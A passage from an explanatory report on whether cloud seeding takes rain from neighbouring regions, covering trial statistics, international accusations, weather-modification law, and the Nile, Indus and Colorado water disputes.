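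Neyman's group found a similar pattern in Arizona, where researchers had run two randomized trials over the Santa Catalina Mountains. At Walnut Gulch, 65 miles away, rainfall was an apparent 40 percent lower on seeded days (P = 0.025). If seeding did nothing, chance would produce such a result about once in 40 tries, which makes this stronger evidence than the Whitetop figure. However, the group looked at several trials, many distances and several types of day, and 40 comparisons would produce about one result like this even if seeding had no effect anywhere.

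Neyman answered "No" to the question of whether seeding was reliably confirmed as a way of relieving drought. He did not claim to have proved that seeding reduces rainfall in neighbouring areas.

### Studies that found gains downwind

Most later reviews suggest the opposite. DeFelice and colleagues reviewed several programmes in the United States and Thailand and concluded that effects outside the target area were "uniformly positive", typically an increase of 5 to 15 percent. Three of the eight authors worked for cloud-seeding companies, North American Weather Consultants and Weather Modification Inc. Three more worked for other consultancies, one for a university and one for a national research centre. The findings may still be right, but staff at North American Weather Consultants produced some of the main evidence, the figures for Utah.

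Those figures come from non-randomized winter seeding in central and southern Utah. The analysts used unseeded years to work out how precipitation at each site relates to precipitation at control sites elsewhere, and then predicted what each site would have received without seeding in 25 seeded winters. Actual precipitation was 14 percent above the prediction in the target area and 12 percent above it up to 40 kilometres downwind. Further out the excess shrank unevenly, and beyond 200 kilometres precipitation was 2 percent below the prediction. DeFelice and colleagues urge great caution with this method, because the relation between precipitation at two places can change with the climate or with land use.

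The Texas programmes were not randomized either. The only randomized programme in the review's summary table was in Santa Barbara, California, and ran in two phases between 1967 and 1974. Its design also suits the question best, because the researchers planned from the start to look for effects outside the target. They seeded some bands of heavier rain within winter storms and left others unseeded. The first phase had 56 seeded and 51 unseeded bands, and the second had 18 and 27. Rain from the seeded bands was about 50 percent higher near the source and 50 to 100 percent higher further away. These increases are well above the 20 percent maximum that GAO credits to cloud seeding, and the samples were small.

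Another randomized trial, in Florida, gave mixed results for neighbouring areas. Rain on seeded days was about 20 percent higher downwind and 10 percent lower upwind.

DeFelice and colleagues suggest that earlier reviews were less favourable because they considered only randomized trials, many of them short or poorly instrumented. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that randomized trials remove errors that make seeding look more effective than it is. DeFelice and colleagues also call for more randomized trials.

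Radar studies come closer to showing the mechanism. Jing, Geerts and Boe (2016), in *The Extra-Area Effect of Orographic Cloud Seeding*, used a mobile radar in Wyoming to observe the foothills about 50 kilometres beyond the seeded mountains. In the seven storms studied, radar echoes there were stronger during seeding than in a comparison area. Jing and Geerts (2015) had earlier found a larger increase on the sheltered side of a mountain than on the windward side, which is consistent with seeded snow taking a while to fall. Both studies compared seeded periods with unseeded ones but did not assign them at random. Radar echoes also measure snow in the air, so the amount that reached the ground remains uncertain. Boe worked for Weather Modification Inc.

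Wang and colleagues report the largest apparent gain over a wide area, from aircraft seeding in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. They used the same kind of prediction as the Utah analysts, with 1978–97 as the unseeded period, and compared it with actual rainfall in seven winters that included 71 seeding operations. Rainfall was 21.67 percent above the prediction at 12 downwind stations (P = 0.0013). It was 17.3 percent above at the nine stations in the target area, but chance could easily explain that difference (P = 0.25).

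This is hard to attribute to seeding, because the gain was larger downwind than in the target and didn't shrink with distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong winds may have carried the particles past the target before they took effect. But there were only about ten seeded days per winter, and the 21.67 percent gain applies to the whole winter's rain. If those days normally brought a fifth of it, seeding would have had to more than double the rain on them. The likelier cause seems to be a change in the weather since the 1990s that increased rain in the east of the province relative to the west, where the control stations are. The low P value doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that rainfall differed from the prediction, not why.

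### Why a loss is so hard to detect

The disagreement has lasted so long mainly because rainfall is so variable. A standard formula gives the number of days a randomized trial needs in each group, seeded and unseeded:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × CV² / d²

Here d is the change to be detected, as a fraction of average rainfall. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of daily rainfall divided by its average. The value 1.96 sets the risk of reporting an effect when there is none at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of size d at 80 percent.

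With a CV of 1, detecting a 10 percent change takes about 1,570 days in each group. Whitetop collected about 40 experimental days per summer, so filling both groups would have taken almost 80 summers. Detecting a 2 percent change takes about 39,200 days in each group, or nearly 2,000 summers in total. That is 25 times as many days because the effect is one-fifth the size and the formula divides by the square of the effect.

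A coefficient of variation of 1 seems about right for Whitetop. With that value and the actual numbers of days, a difference of at least 21 percent in either direction would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time, close to the one in eight that follows from the Berkeley group's figures. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 40 percent or more.

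Researchers need fewer days if they use a *covariate*, a measurement that helps predict rainfall in the area of interest but that seeding doesn't affect. If its correlation with that rainfall is r, the number of days needed is multiplied by 1 − r². On unseeded days at Whitetop, the correlation between the target and control areas was 0.58 for rain and 0.71 for the area of radar echo, according to Braham. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical covariate that is much better.

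| Correlation with covariate | Days per group to detect 10% | Days per group to detect 2% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,570 | 39,200 |
| 0.58 | 1,040 | 26,000 |
| 0.71 | 780 | 19,500 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 7,500 |

If a covariate had a correlation of 0.9 with rainfall, a long trial could detect a 10 percent change, but detecting a 2 percent change would still take generations. Good covariates are harder to find for downwind areas than for the target area. The best predictor of rain in one valley is usually rain in the next, and if seeding may affect rain 200 kilometres away, the next valley isn't a safe control. A weather forecast made before the aircraft take off avoids this problem to the extent that it is accurate.

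Long records of ordinary seeding operations provide many more days of data, but their main weakness is bias. If the relation between rainfall at the control sites and the downwind sites has changed for reasons other than seeding, another 20 years of data will let researchers measure that change more precisely, but they will still attribute it to seeding.

A trial that finds no significant loss may therefore be very weak evidence that a neighbour lost no rain. If seeding reduced a neighbour's rain by 10 percent, a trial of Whitetop's size without a covariate would miss the loss almost nine times out of ten. Even if such a trial found no difference between seeded and unseeded days, its margin of error would run from a 28 percent loss to a 28 percent gain.

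The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt large reported gains and losses. In a trial of that size, a difference must be at least 28 percent to count as significant, so if the true effect is 10 percent, every significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the true effect or has the wrong sign. If rainfall varied as much between rain bands at Santa Barbara as it did between days at Whitetop, the thresholds there were about 38 percent in the first phase and 60 percent in the second. Chance may have produced both the 40 percent loss at Walnut Gulch and the gains of 50 to 100 percent in California, or exaggerated small effects.

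How much this matters depends on the size of the area affected. If seeding adds 10 percent to one district's rain and takes 2 percent from a downwind area five times as large with the same average rainfall, the neighbours lose as much water as the district gains. No trial so far could have detected such a transfer.

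## Accusations of stolen rain and the law of weather modification

No cloud seeding trial has been large enough to rule out a moderate loss of rain downwind. People have accused their neighbours of taking rain, but nobody measured a loss in the four disputes below, which range from a state senator's question to a wartime rumour.

### Idaho and California

In February 1994 Idaho state senator John Peavey asked a policy group at the University of Idaho to study whether cloud seeding in California was reducing precipitation in southern Idaho. Californian utilities and others had run roughly ten to twenty seeding projects a year for two decades, mostly over mountains in winter.

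The rainfall records did not support Peavey. MacCracken and O'Laughlin (1996), in *California Cloud Seeding and Idaho Precipitation*, found that five weather stations in southern Idaho averaged 17.4 inches a year from 1917 to 1969 and 19.5 inches from 1970 to 1991, when most of the seeding took place. This didn't settle the matter, as they acknowledged, because Idaho might have been wetter still without the seeding. Their better argument was that Idaho was too far away. The furthest recorded downwind effect was 180 miles, and Boise is about 410 miles from the crest of the Sierra Nevada east of Santa Barbara. Idaho's recent droughts had also covered most of the western United States, far more land than seeding could plausibly affect.

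They concluded that California's seeding didn't appear to increase or decrease Idaho's precipitation, but called the subject "still open to debate". Two of the draft's four reviewers worked for North American Weather Consultants, the seeding company, which could have given suspicious Idaho farmers a reason to doubt the conclusion.

MacCracken and O'Laughlin also mention that California had more seeding projects in drought years. Anyone comparing seeding flights with rainfall would therefore have found more flights, and more complaints, in dry years even if seeding had no effect.

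### Iran, Israel and the Emirates

In July 2018 Brigadier General Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's Civil Defense Organization, said that joint teams from Israel and another, unnamed country in the region were working to stop clouds over Iran from releasing rain. He cited a survey in which high mountains from Afghanistan to the Mediterranean had snow everywhere except in Iran, according to Ynet News' *Iranian general says Israel stealing Iran's clouds*. The head of Iran's meteorological service replied that no country can steal snow or clouds. Jalali later backed away from the claim, but Iran has repeatedly accused the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia of the same thing, according to RFE/RL's *Stealing Rain From Neighbors?*.

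The accusation returned in April 2026, after a ceasefire had paused the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. A post attributed to the Iranian embassy in Afghanistan said that Iran had destroyed a secret climate centre in the UAE, and that heavy rain and a 5-degree drop in temperature had followed in Iran and Iraq. The embassy may not have written it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes the post as deleted, with no archived copy, and Tolba's *Clouds of Conspiracy* (2026) found no evidence that it had ever appeared on the embassy's official accounts.

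The UAE's rain research programme is public, and DW found no reports of an attack on it. Tolba compared temperatures in 14 Iranian and Iraqi cities over the two weeks before the post and found that the average rose from 13.6 °C in the first week to 15.4 °C in the second. Rainfall across Iran was within the normal range, though Tehran had 38 percent less than its long-term average. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, had forecast the heavy rain in western Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iraqi forecasters had predicted, months before the war began, that 2026 would be wet. The 158 related posts that Tolba sampled still drew about 13.7 million views.

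Accusers cited missing snow as evidence of theft in 2018 and the arrival of rain as evidence that the theft had stopped in 2026. If both drought and rain are taken to support an accusation, no weather record can be evidence against it.

### India and Sky River

China launched the Sky River cloud-seeding project on the Tibetan Plateau in 2016. *Chinese Cloud Seeding Practices on the Tibetan Plateau* (De Guglielmo Weber and Jash, 2025) describes its goal as intercepting part of the Indian monsoon and sending it north to the Yellow River basin, which would gain 5 to 10 billion cubic metres of water a year. China has installed more than 500 seeding generators on the ground and ultimately wants tens of thousands across up to 1.6 million square kilometres.

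The Indian complaints grew out of a flood. In 2017 Himanta Biswa Sarma, a minister in the state of Assam, said that neither Assam nor Arunachal Pradesh, the state upstream, had received unusual rain. He asked where the water had come from and complained that China was not sharing its river data. In 2018 he blamed Chinese interference in Tibet's ecosystem. *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground* (Razdan, 2026) quotes his warning that year of "huge ramifications" if Sky River went ahead. India's foreign ministry said it was premature to draw a link with the floods, but confirmed that the river data had not arrived.

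Sarma had no measurements connecting seeding to the flood. The most alarming evidence was China's own description of the Sky River project, and China probably cannot do what it describes. *Kazakhstan Seeds Clouds as Kyrgyzstan Questions Regional Impact* (Bland, 2026) summarizes the WMO's position that weather systems contain too much energy for seeding to redirect the winds that carry water vapour. If Sky River instead works like ordinary seeding, its target is only 3 to 6 millimetres of extra precipitation a year over the full 1.6 million square kilometres, too little to distinguish from year-to-year variation.

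River data could have partly answered Sarma's question. China has three gauging stations on the upper Brahmaputra, and their readings would have shown how much of the floodwater came from Tibet, but not what caused the rain there. The agreement under which China supplied those readings expired in June 2023, and the two governments had not renewed it when de Guglielmo Weber and Jash wrote. India's suspicion also has much to do with Chinese dams, which really can hold water back.

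### Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

In mid-May 2026 Kazakhstan began seeding clouds over its southern Turkistan region using aircraft from the UAE's National Center of Meteorology. The aircraft release salt particles, and the project is meant to benefit more than 900,000 hectares of farmland.

The day after the project began, Kazakhstan's weather service, Kazhydromet, forecast heavy rain in three southern regions between 19 and 21 May. The storms arrived as forecast, and to anyone who knew only the dates, they could look like a result of the seeding. People on social media took them for one, and Kazhydromet had to explain that a natural cyclone had caused them. Weather models don't account for seeding, so the forecast was a fair estimate of the weather without it. The storms also covered three regions, while the ministry behind the project says its method reaches about five kilometres, according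 to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan becomes the first in Central Asia to launch an artificial rain*.

The argument soon spread to Kyrgyzstan. Akylbek Japarov, a former Kyrgyz prime minister, warned that widespread use of the technology could have lasting effects on a region whose glaciers are already melting quickly. Kanatbek Kumushbek, a Kyrgyz expert quoted in K-News' *Благо или зло?* (2026), wanted talks with Kazakhstan. He also urged the Kyrgyz weather service to immediately record rainfall, glacier mass and the level of Lake Issyk-Kul, because any later claim would need figures from before the seeding.

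Kazakh officials denied any harm but said less about procedure. Kazhydromet called the effects "local and short-lived", according to New Vision's *Parched and desperate for rain, Kazakhstan turns to cloud-seeding* (2026). A deputy ecology minister referred journalists to the ministry of artificial intelligence when they asked whether Kazakhstan had notified its neighbours or reached any agreement with them. The state's Center for Digital Government Support gave the fullest reply, telling RFE/RL that scientists had found no evidence that local seeding in one country reduces rainfall in another.

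That is accurate but only weakly reassuring, because seeding trials can detect little downwind. The evidence of benefit was also weak. Crews had completed eleven flights by 13 July, and officials were still analysing the results. On a flight that journalists joined that month, the crew found no cloud to seed. The dispute was still unresolved in August.

### Why the suspicion lasts

Conflict over rain can arise from a suspicion that nobody can refute, even if nobody has lost any rain, and the weather gives people many occasions for suspicion. Suppose a region has a one-in-five chance each month of a flood, a damaging storm or a notable dry spell. If the months are independent, a year-long seeding programme has a 93 percent chance of coinciding with at least one such event. Opponents can then blame the programme for that event, and its operators can't show what would have happened otherwise.

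People can also cite one unproved accusation to support another. During the Kazakh dispute, a professor at a Kazakh university told RFE/RL, as if it were established, that the technology China had introduced in Tibet harms neighbouring countries.

People seem most likely to suspect neighbours they already resent. De Guglielmo Weber and Jash cite a French ethnologist's work on northern Spain in the 1970s and 1980s, where farmers spoke of phantom planes stealing rain. He linked the rumours partly to small farmers' resentment of larger operations.

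Governments add to their neighbours' suspicions when they oversell cloud seeding at home. Kazakhstan's launch materials mention 10 to 20 percent more rain under favourable conditions, and a Kyrgyz reader who believes that figure can reasonably wonder where the water will come from. Neighbours would find more comfort in the sceptical view that seeding often adds little or nothing, but a ministry would find it awkward to say so when launching a programme.

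### What the treaties cover

International law covers the hostile use of weather modification more fully than its use for water supply. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to make supply routes through Laos impassable. The reaction helped produce the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD. Its parties agree not to use environmental modification against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. An accompanying understanding defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season.

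A deliberate drought like the one Jalali described could meet that definition, although Iran signed ENMOD without ratifying it and Israel never joined. The convention doesn't help Kyrgyzstan or India much, because it doesn't restrict peaceful uses. An agent that seeds clouds for its own region's crops and ignores the effect on its neighbour is indifferent rather than hostile.

In the Kazakh case, Bulat Yessekin, who coordinates a Central Asian group of water experts, told RFE/RL that the 1991 Espoo Convention on environmental impact assessment across borders obliges Kazakhstan to consult and carry out assessments before doing anything that may affect neighbouring regions. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are both parties, but the convention imposes this duty only for listed activities, such as oil refineries and large dams, that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. Cloud seeding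 isn't on the list. For unlisted activities, a country that thinks it may suffer harm can ask for discussions, and the assessment rules then apply only if both countries agree. Kyrgyzstan could therefore request discussions under the convention, but Kazakhstan doesn't appear to have broken it by starting cloud seeding without them.

Customary international law also requires states to take care not to cause significant harm across their borders. To use this rule against a seeding programme, a state would have to show a serious risk of such harm, and the evidence needed to do so again hardly exists.

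Two older documents address weather modification directly. Under a 1975 agreement, the United States and Canada notify each other of weather modification within 200 miles of their border, and of projects farther away that may significantly affect the other country's atmosphere. In 1980 the UN Environment Programme adopted non-binding provisions that recommend notice and consultation between states more generally.

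### American courts and the problem of proof

American courts have had to decide who, if anyone, has a right to natural rain, and they have disagreed.

In *Slutsky v. City of New York* (1950), the owners of a Catskill Mountains resort sued to stop the city from seeding clouds to fill its reservoirs, because they feared that rain would drive away their guests. The judge held that they had no property right in the clouds or their moisture, and that a remote possibility of inconvenience to a resort did not outweigh the water supply of about ten million people.

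Texas ranchers sued Southwest Weather Research, which was seeding clouds for farmers who wanted protection from hail. The ranchers said the seeding reduced their rain. In *Southwest Weather Research v. Duncan* (1958), an appeals court held that landowners are entitled to the rain that nature provides from the clouds above their land. It upheld a temporary ban on seeding but limited it to the air over the ranchers' own property. The Texas Supreme Court left a temporary ban in place in 1959 without finally deciding who owned the rain.

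The ranchers' evidence included testimony that clouds broke up after aircraft seeded them. This is weak evidence because, as MacCracken and O'Laughlin point out, a cloud can form, rain and disappear in less than an hour without seeding. It was enough because the ranchers were asking only for a halt to seeding until trial.

In *Pennsylvania Natural Weather Association v. Blue Ridge Weather Modification Association* (1968), a Pennsylvania court heard a similar complaint against fruit growers who seeded clouds to prevent hail. The court accepted that landowners have some right to natural rain, although the public interest can override it. It still refused to stop the seeding because the plaintiffs had not proved that it caused their losses.

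Claims for damages have also failed because plaintiffs couldn't prove that seeding caused their losses. As of 1994, no American court had ever ordered a seeding operator or sponsor to pay damages, according to a legal scholar cited by MacCracken and O'Laughlin. In one review of eight cases, six concerned floods and two concerned lost precipitation.

A farmer who really had lost rain to seeding would face the same difficulty. Suppose a field normally gets 100 units of rain, a drought cuts this to 60, and seeding upwind removes a tenth of what remains. The farmer receives 54 units and is short by 46, of which the seeding caused 6. To win damages, the farmer would have to separate those 6 units from the 40 lost to the drought, which most scientific trials could not do.

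The burden of proof has mattered more in practice than the ownership of rain. Cloud seeding continues if the neighbour must prove harm, but on the same evidence it would probably stop if the operator had to prove that there was none.

### Reporting rules and state bans

MacCracken and O'Laughlin found only one US federal law on weather modification, which dates from 1971. It requires people who modify the weather to report what they do, but they need no federal permit, and the law gives neighbouring states no say. Half the states had passed their own laws by then, requiring licences, permits or notice to the authorities. A report with a proper map can at least show whether anyone was seeding upwind on a given day, but GAO found that many reports lack one.

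Some states have recently gone much further and banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight. Tennessee did so in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025, and Florida made it a felony. In July 2025, a member of Congress proposed a national ban days after deadly floods in central Texas. Many people online blamed the floods on a company that had seeded clouds there shortly before, and their main evidence was the timing, as in Kazakhstan.

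These bans remove the problem of proof, since a prosecutor needs to show only what somebody released and why. But a state can ban seeding only within its own territory. If seeding takes rain from places downwind, Florida's ban protects its neighbours but does not stop aircraft from seeding upwind of Florida. If seeding increases rain downwind, the ban leaves the neighbours with less rain. Nevada's water authority, which helps pay for seeding in Colorado and Utah, would presumably object to a ban in either state.

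### Whether neighbours are owed notice anyway

Many atmospheric scientists consider the fears unfounded. Robert Rauber, a University of Illinois professor who worked on the SNOWIE experiment, told RFE/RL that artificial rain in one country could not reduce rainfall in neighbouring states. "The effects are very local," he said.

A rough upper limit, which doesn't require detecting any effect of the seeding, supports him in the Kazakh case. Suppose the seeding raises rainfall by 20 percent, a very optimistic figure, over all 9,110 square kilometres of targeted farmland, and that this land normally gets about 200 millimetres a year. The gain is 40 millimetres, or 364 million cubic metres. If all of it would otherwise have fallen on Kyrgyzstan, which covers about 200,000 square kilometres, the country would lose less than 2 millimetres a year on average, out of roughly 500. The Center for Digital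 Government Support could have published a calculation like this, which would have been more persuasive than saying that nobody has found evidence.

The limit is less reassuring for a single district. If the whole loss fell on one valley of 5,000 square kilometres, it would come to 73 millimetres, and farmers there would suffer. The limit also rises with the size of the programme, and Sky River's target is 14 to 27 times as much water. The calculation leaves out less direct effects, such as shade from drifting cloud.

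Yessekin's case for consultation doesn't depend on showing harm. He said that when a neighbour starts repairing a roof or a floor, it is normal to ask how the work may affect you. This seems right, and it is compatible with Rauber's view. Rauber was answering a question about rainfall, and Yessekin was talking about what neighbours can expect of each other before that question is answered. The United States and Canada agreed to exchange notices without first settling whether seeding near their border did any damage.

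A government that sends formal notice may seem to admit a risk it considers imaginary, and a hostile neighbour may treat consultation as a veto. Notice may also fail to calm anyone. Kazakhstan publicised its project, and fewer people would have connected the May storms with seeding if it hadn't. But the public had no record of where and when the aircraft had flown to compare with the forecast. Kazakhstan could have published one with very little trouble, even if Rauber is entirely right.

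## Conflicts over the Nile, the Indus and the Colorado

River gauges show how much water a dam holds back, so a government that builds one can't claim that nobody has measured a loss, as a government accused of taking rain can. The disputes over the Nile, the Indus and the Colorado have still lasted for decades, which suggests that doubt about the cause isn't the main reason neighbours quarrel over water.

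### How a dam changes the river below it

Leaving aside seepage and the rain that falls on the lake, the water that leaves a reservoir over any period is

release = inflow − evaporation − increase in storage

Filling a new reservoir takes water from the downstream neighbour once, but evaporation from the reservoir takes some every year. After the first filling, storage rises in some months and falls in others. If these changes cancel out, the dam changes when water reaches the neighbour but reduces the total only through evaporation.

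A change in when water arrives can help or harm a downstream region more than the loss of volume does. Suppose a river carries 80 units in the wet half of the year and 20 in the dry half. The region downstream has no reservoir and can use at most 40 units in each half. A new dam upstream loses 4 units a year to evaporation.

| | Wet half | Dry half | Total at the border | Used downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
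| No dam | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Even releases | 48 | 48 | 96 | 80 |
| Releases mostly in the wet half | 86 | 10 | 96 | 50 |

If the dam releases water evenly through the year, the neighbour gains 20 units of usable water, so the spillover coefficient is negative. If the dam's owner wants most of its electricity in the wet season, the neighbour loses 10 units. The same amount of water crosses the border each year in both cases. Canada and the United States based the Columbia River Treaty on the idea that upstream storage can help the country downstream, as in the first case.

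A downstream region with a large reservoir can store water whenever it arrives, so what matters is mainly the volume. A region without one also needs warning. If the operators of its waterworks don't know the river will drop, they can't prepare, and their intake pipe may end up above the water. The upstream operator can therefore do harm just by withholding its plans.

### The Nile

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, near the Sudanese border, in 2011. It started filling the reservoir in July 2020 and inaugurated the dam on 9 September 2025. The reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic metres, while the Blue Nile carries about 49 billion in an average year. If Ethiopia had filled the reservoir evenly over the six rainy seasons from 2020 to 2025, it would have held back about 12 billion cubic metres a year, a quarter of the river's flow. Evaporation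 from the reservoir is usually estimated at under 2 billion a year.

In 1959, Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile's entire average annual flow of 84 billion cubic metres between them, with 55.5 billion for Egypt, 18.5 billion for Sudan and 10 billion for evaporation behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam. Ethiopia, whose highlands supply most of the water, wasn't a party to the agreement and received no share. Under this division, any water Ethiopia keeps counts as a loss to Egypt or Sudan.

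The reservoir at Aswan can hold almost two years of the Nile's average flow, so the season in which water arrives matters little to Egypt. Egypt's main fear, unlike Sudan's, is a run of dry years in which Ethiopia refills its own reservoir while Aswan runs low. In 2020, negotiators discussed treating an inflow below roughly 35 to 40 billion cubic metres a year as a drought that would require Ethiopia to release extra water, but Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan never concluded a deal.

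Sudan has much less storage and could benefit greatly from a steadier river, with smaller floods and more water in the dry season. It has also suffered most directly from unexpected changes in the flow. When the dam began filling in July 2020, Sudan's water ministry reported that the flow had dropped by 90 million cubic metres a day and that several drinking-water stations had stopped working. When parts of Sudan flooded soon after the dam's inauguration in 2025, Egypt blamed sudden releases from the dam, and Ethiopia replied that the dam had made the flood smaller. Both could be partly right, since a dam can hold back water over a season and still make flooding worse in a particular week. Daily figures for inflow and release would settle most of the argument, but no operating agreement specifies which figures Ethiopia must supply or how quickly.

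Egypt and Sudan want a legally binding agreement on how Ethiopia runs the dam. Ethiopia says none is needed and that it means no harm, according to Anadolu's *Krizler ve iç çatışmalar Mısır ile Etiyopya arasında Hedasi Barajı için müzakerelerin*. Talks resumed in 2023 and stopped again in 2024. Italy offered to mediate in about September 2026, and the United States renewed its offer soon afterwards, according to Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026). Then in October, Egypt's water minister said Cairo had exhausted every path of negotiation, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026). On 2 November, Egypt and Sudan repeated their demand and called their water security "indivisible", according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke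 Nile Water Rights* (2026).

Ethiopia has little reason to sign an agreement now that the reservoir is full, and Egypt can't threaten to retaliate in kind. On the other hand, filling the reservoir caused the largest single loss of water, and that is over. The issues still open are drought releases, which would leave Ethiopia worse off in some years, and data sharing, which would hardly affect it. An agreement on data alone might be possible, though Egypt may fear that accepting one would weaken its claim to drought releases.

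### Four doctrines and four different answers

Each side can find a legal principle that supports it. *Absolute territorial sovereignty* lets a state use the water on its territory as it likes. Lawyers also call it the Harmon doctrine, after a US attorney general who argued in 1895 that the United States owed Mexico nothing for water taken from the Rio Grande. The United States still promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet a year in 1906. *Absolute territorial integrity* lets a downstream state demand the river's full natural flow. Patel and Ramachandran observe that upstream states tend to favour the first principle and downstream states the second, and that the two contradict each other, so neither may be usable in practice.

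Under *prior appropriation*, whoever used the water first has the first claim, and the newest users lose their supply first in a shortage. Western US states apply this rule within their borders. It protects people who have built farms and cities around the water, but it penalizes countries that were too poor to build dams early.

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, in force since 2014, requires states to use a shared river in an equitable and reasonable way, considering factors such as the people who depend on it, existing and potential uses, and the available alternatives. States must also take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to one another, exchange data regularly and give notice of projects that may have significant adverse effects. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether equitable use or the prevention of harm takes priority. The text leans towards equitable use,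 because a state that causes significant harm must try to remedy it with "due regard" for the equitable-use rules. Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan all abstained when the General Assembly adopted the convention.

These rules give very different results on the Nile. Suppose Ethiopia wants to store 10 billion cubic metres in one year, and Egypt and Sudan have a claim, based on older uses, to the Blue Nile's average flow of 49 billion. The table shows how much Ethiopia could store under each rule, in billions of cubic metres. The convention gives no number, so the last column assumes, for illustration, that the three countries agree on a tenth of the flow as Ethiopia's equitable share.

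| Blue Nile flow that year | Sovereignty | Integrity | Prior appropriation | Agreed tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (dry) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 49 (average) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 60 (wet) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Integrity and prior appropriation lead to the same result except in a wet year, when prior appropriation lets Ethiopia store the surplus once the older users have all they can claim. The table can't give a single result for the rule against significant harm, because that depends on how full the reservoir at Aswan is. Storing 3.5 billion cubic metres might do no noticeable harm when the reservoir is full but serious harm when it is nearly empty. An Ethiopian operator would need Egypt's data as well as its own to follow this rule.

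Actual use of the Nile has favoured the downstream countries. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) turns the doctrines into formulas for dividing a river and compares the results with what Tanzania, Uganda, South Sudan, Sudan and Egypt take. Their use was closer to the integrity doctrine than to the sovereignty doctrine. The comparison leaves out Ethiopia, the country at the centre of the dispute, but Ethiopia used very little of the Blue Nile before the dam, so including it would probably have strengthened the finding.

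### The Indus

India and Pakistan avoided most of these questions in 1960 by assigning each country whole rivers instead of amounts of water. The Indus Waters Treaty gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry roughly 80 percent of the basin's water (King's Global Affairs, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*, 2026). Upstream India may also use the western rivers for some irrigation, storage and hydropower. Pakistan's supply depends on the flow of the western rivers, and the two countries don't have to agree on how much water the basin holds. This simplicity is probably one reason the treaty outlasted several wars.

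Because India can build power plants on rivers assigned to Pakistan, the treaty also regulates when India can hold back water. On the Chenab, one of these rivers, India may fill a new reservoir only between 21 June and 31 August, when the river is high, and must leave at least 55,000 cubic feet per second (about 1,560 cubic metres) flowing above Marala, just inside Pakistan. The two countries must exchange daily flow records every month.

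On 23 April 2025, a day after militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". Naho Mirumachi, who studies transboundary water politics at King's College London, points out that the word isn't in the treaty, which allows the parties only to modify or terminate it.

India didn't have enough storage on the western rivers to hold back much of Pakistan's water, so suspending the Indus Waters Treaty couldn't quickly change the annual volume Pakistan received. It could affect when the water arrived and what Pakistan was told about it. In early May 2025, outside the monsoon season, India flushed silt out of reservoirs on the Chenab and refilled them. Pakistani officials reported that the flow reaching them briefly fell by about 90%. That August, India sent Pakistan flood warnings voluntarily, as a humanitarian gesture, through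 its embassy instead of the treaty's commission.

A court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously on 31 August 2026 that India could not suspend or terminate the Indus Waters Treaty on its own, according to Radio Pakistan's *Court of Arbitration rules IWT remains fully in force* (2026). CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026) reports that the court also ordered India to curb work on two hydropower projects in Kashmir. A neutral expert is due to rule on India's projects by July 2027, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026).

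India rejected the award and insists that the treaty remains suspended (Sam, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*, 2026). Its terms had not changed by October (Business Standard, *The river in between*, 2026). For now, geography and India's lack of dams protect most of the water that flows to Pakistan better than the court can, but that protection will weaken if India builds more storage.

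### The Colorado

The seven US states that share the Colorado have a common government, a common supreme court and very accurate measurements of the river's flow. Their dispute is as much about a shortage of water to meet the agreed allocations as about trust. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year (9.25 billion cubic metres) to the Upper Basin of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the same to the Lower Basin of Arizona, California and Nevada. The 1944 treaty with Mexico added 1.5 million acre-feet, for a total of 16.5 million. The negotiators of 1922 had relied on records from unusually wet years, and since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged roughly 12.5 million acre-feet a year.

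The doctrine of prior appropriation, which gives the first user of water the senior right to it, helps explain why the upper Colorado River states were in a hurry to reach a compact. In June 1922 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine between states for the first time, in Wyoming v. Colorado. The upper states were growing slowly and feared that California would claim the river by using it first. The Colorado River Compact, signed that November, reserved water for their future use.

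The Colorado River Compact of 1922 used a fixed volume to divide the river, which shifted the risk of drought onto the upper states. Under the compact, those states "will not cause" the flow to the Lower Basin to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. If the river yields 15 million acre-feet in a year, ignoring Mexico's share, each basin gets 7.5 million. If the flow drops by 20 percent, to 12 million, and the Lower Basin still gets 7.5 million, the Upper Basin is left with 4.5 million, a drop of 40 percent. Equal shares would give each basin 6 million.

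The upper states reply that they have never used their full allotment, and that drought will be the cause if the flow falls short. The dispute over the compact is therefore about what would cause a shortfall, even though everyone can see the river's gauges.

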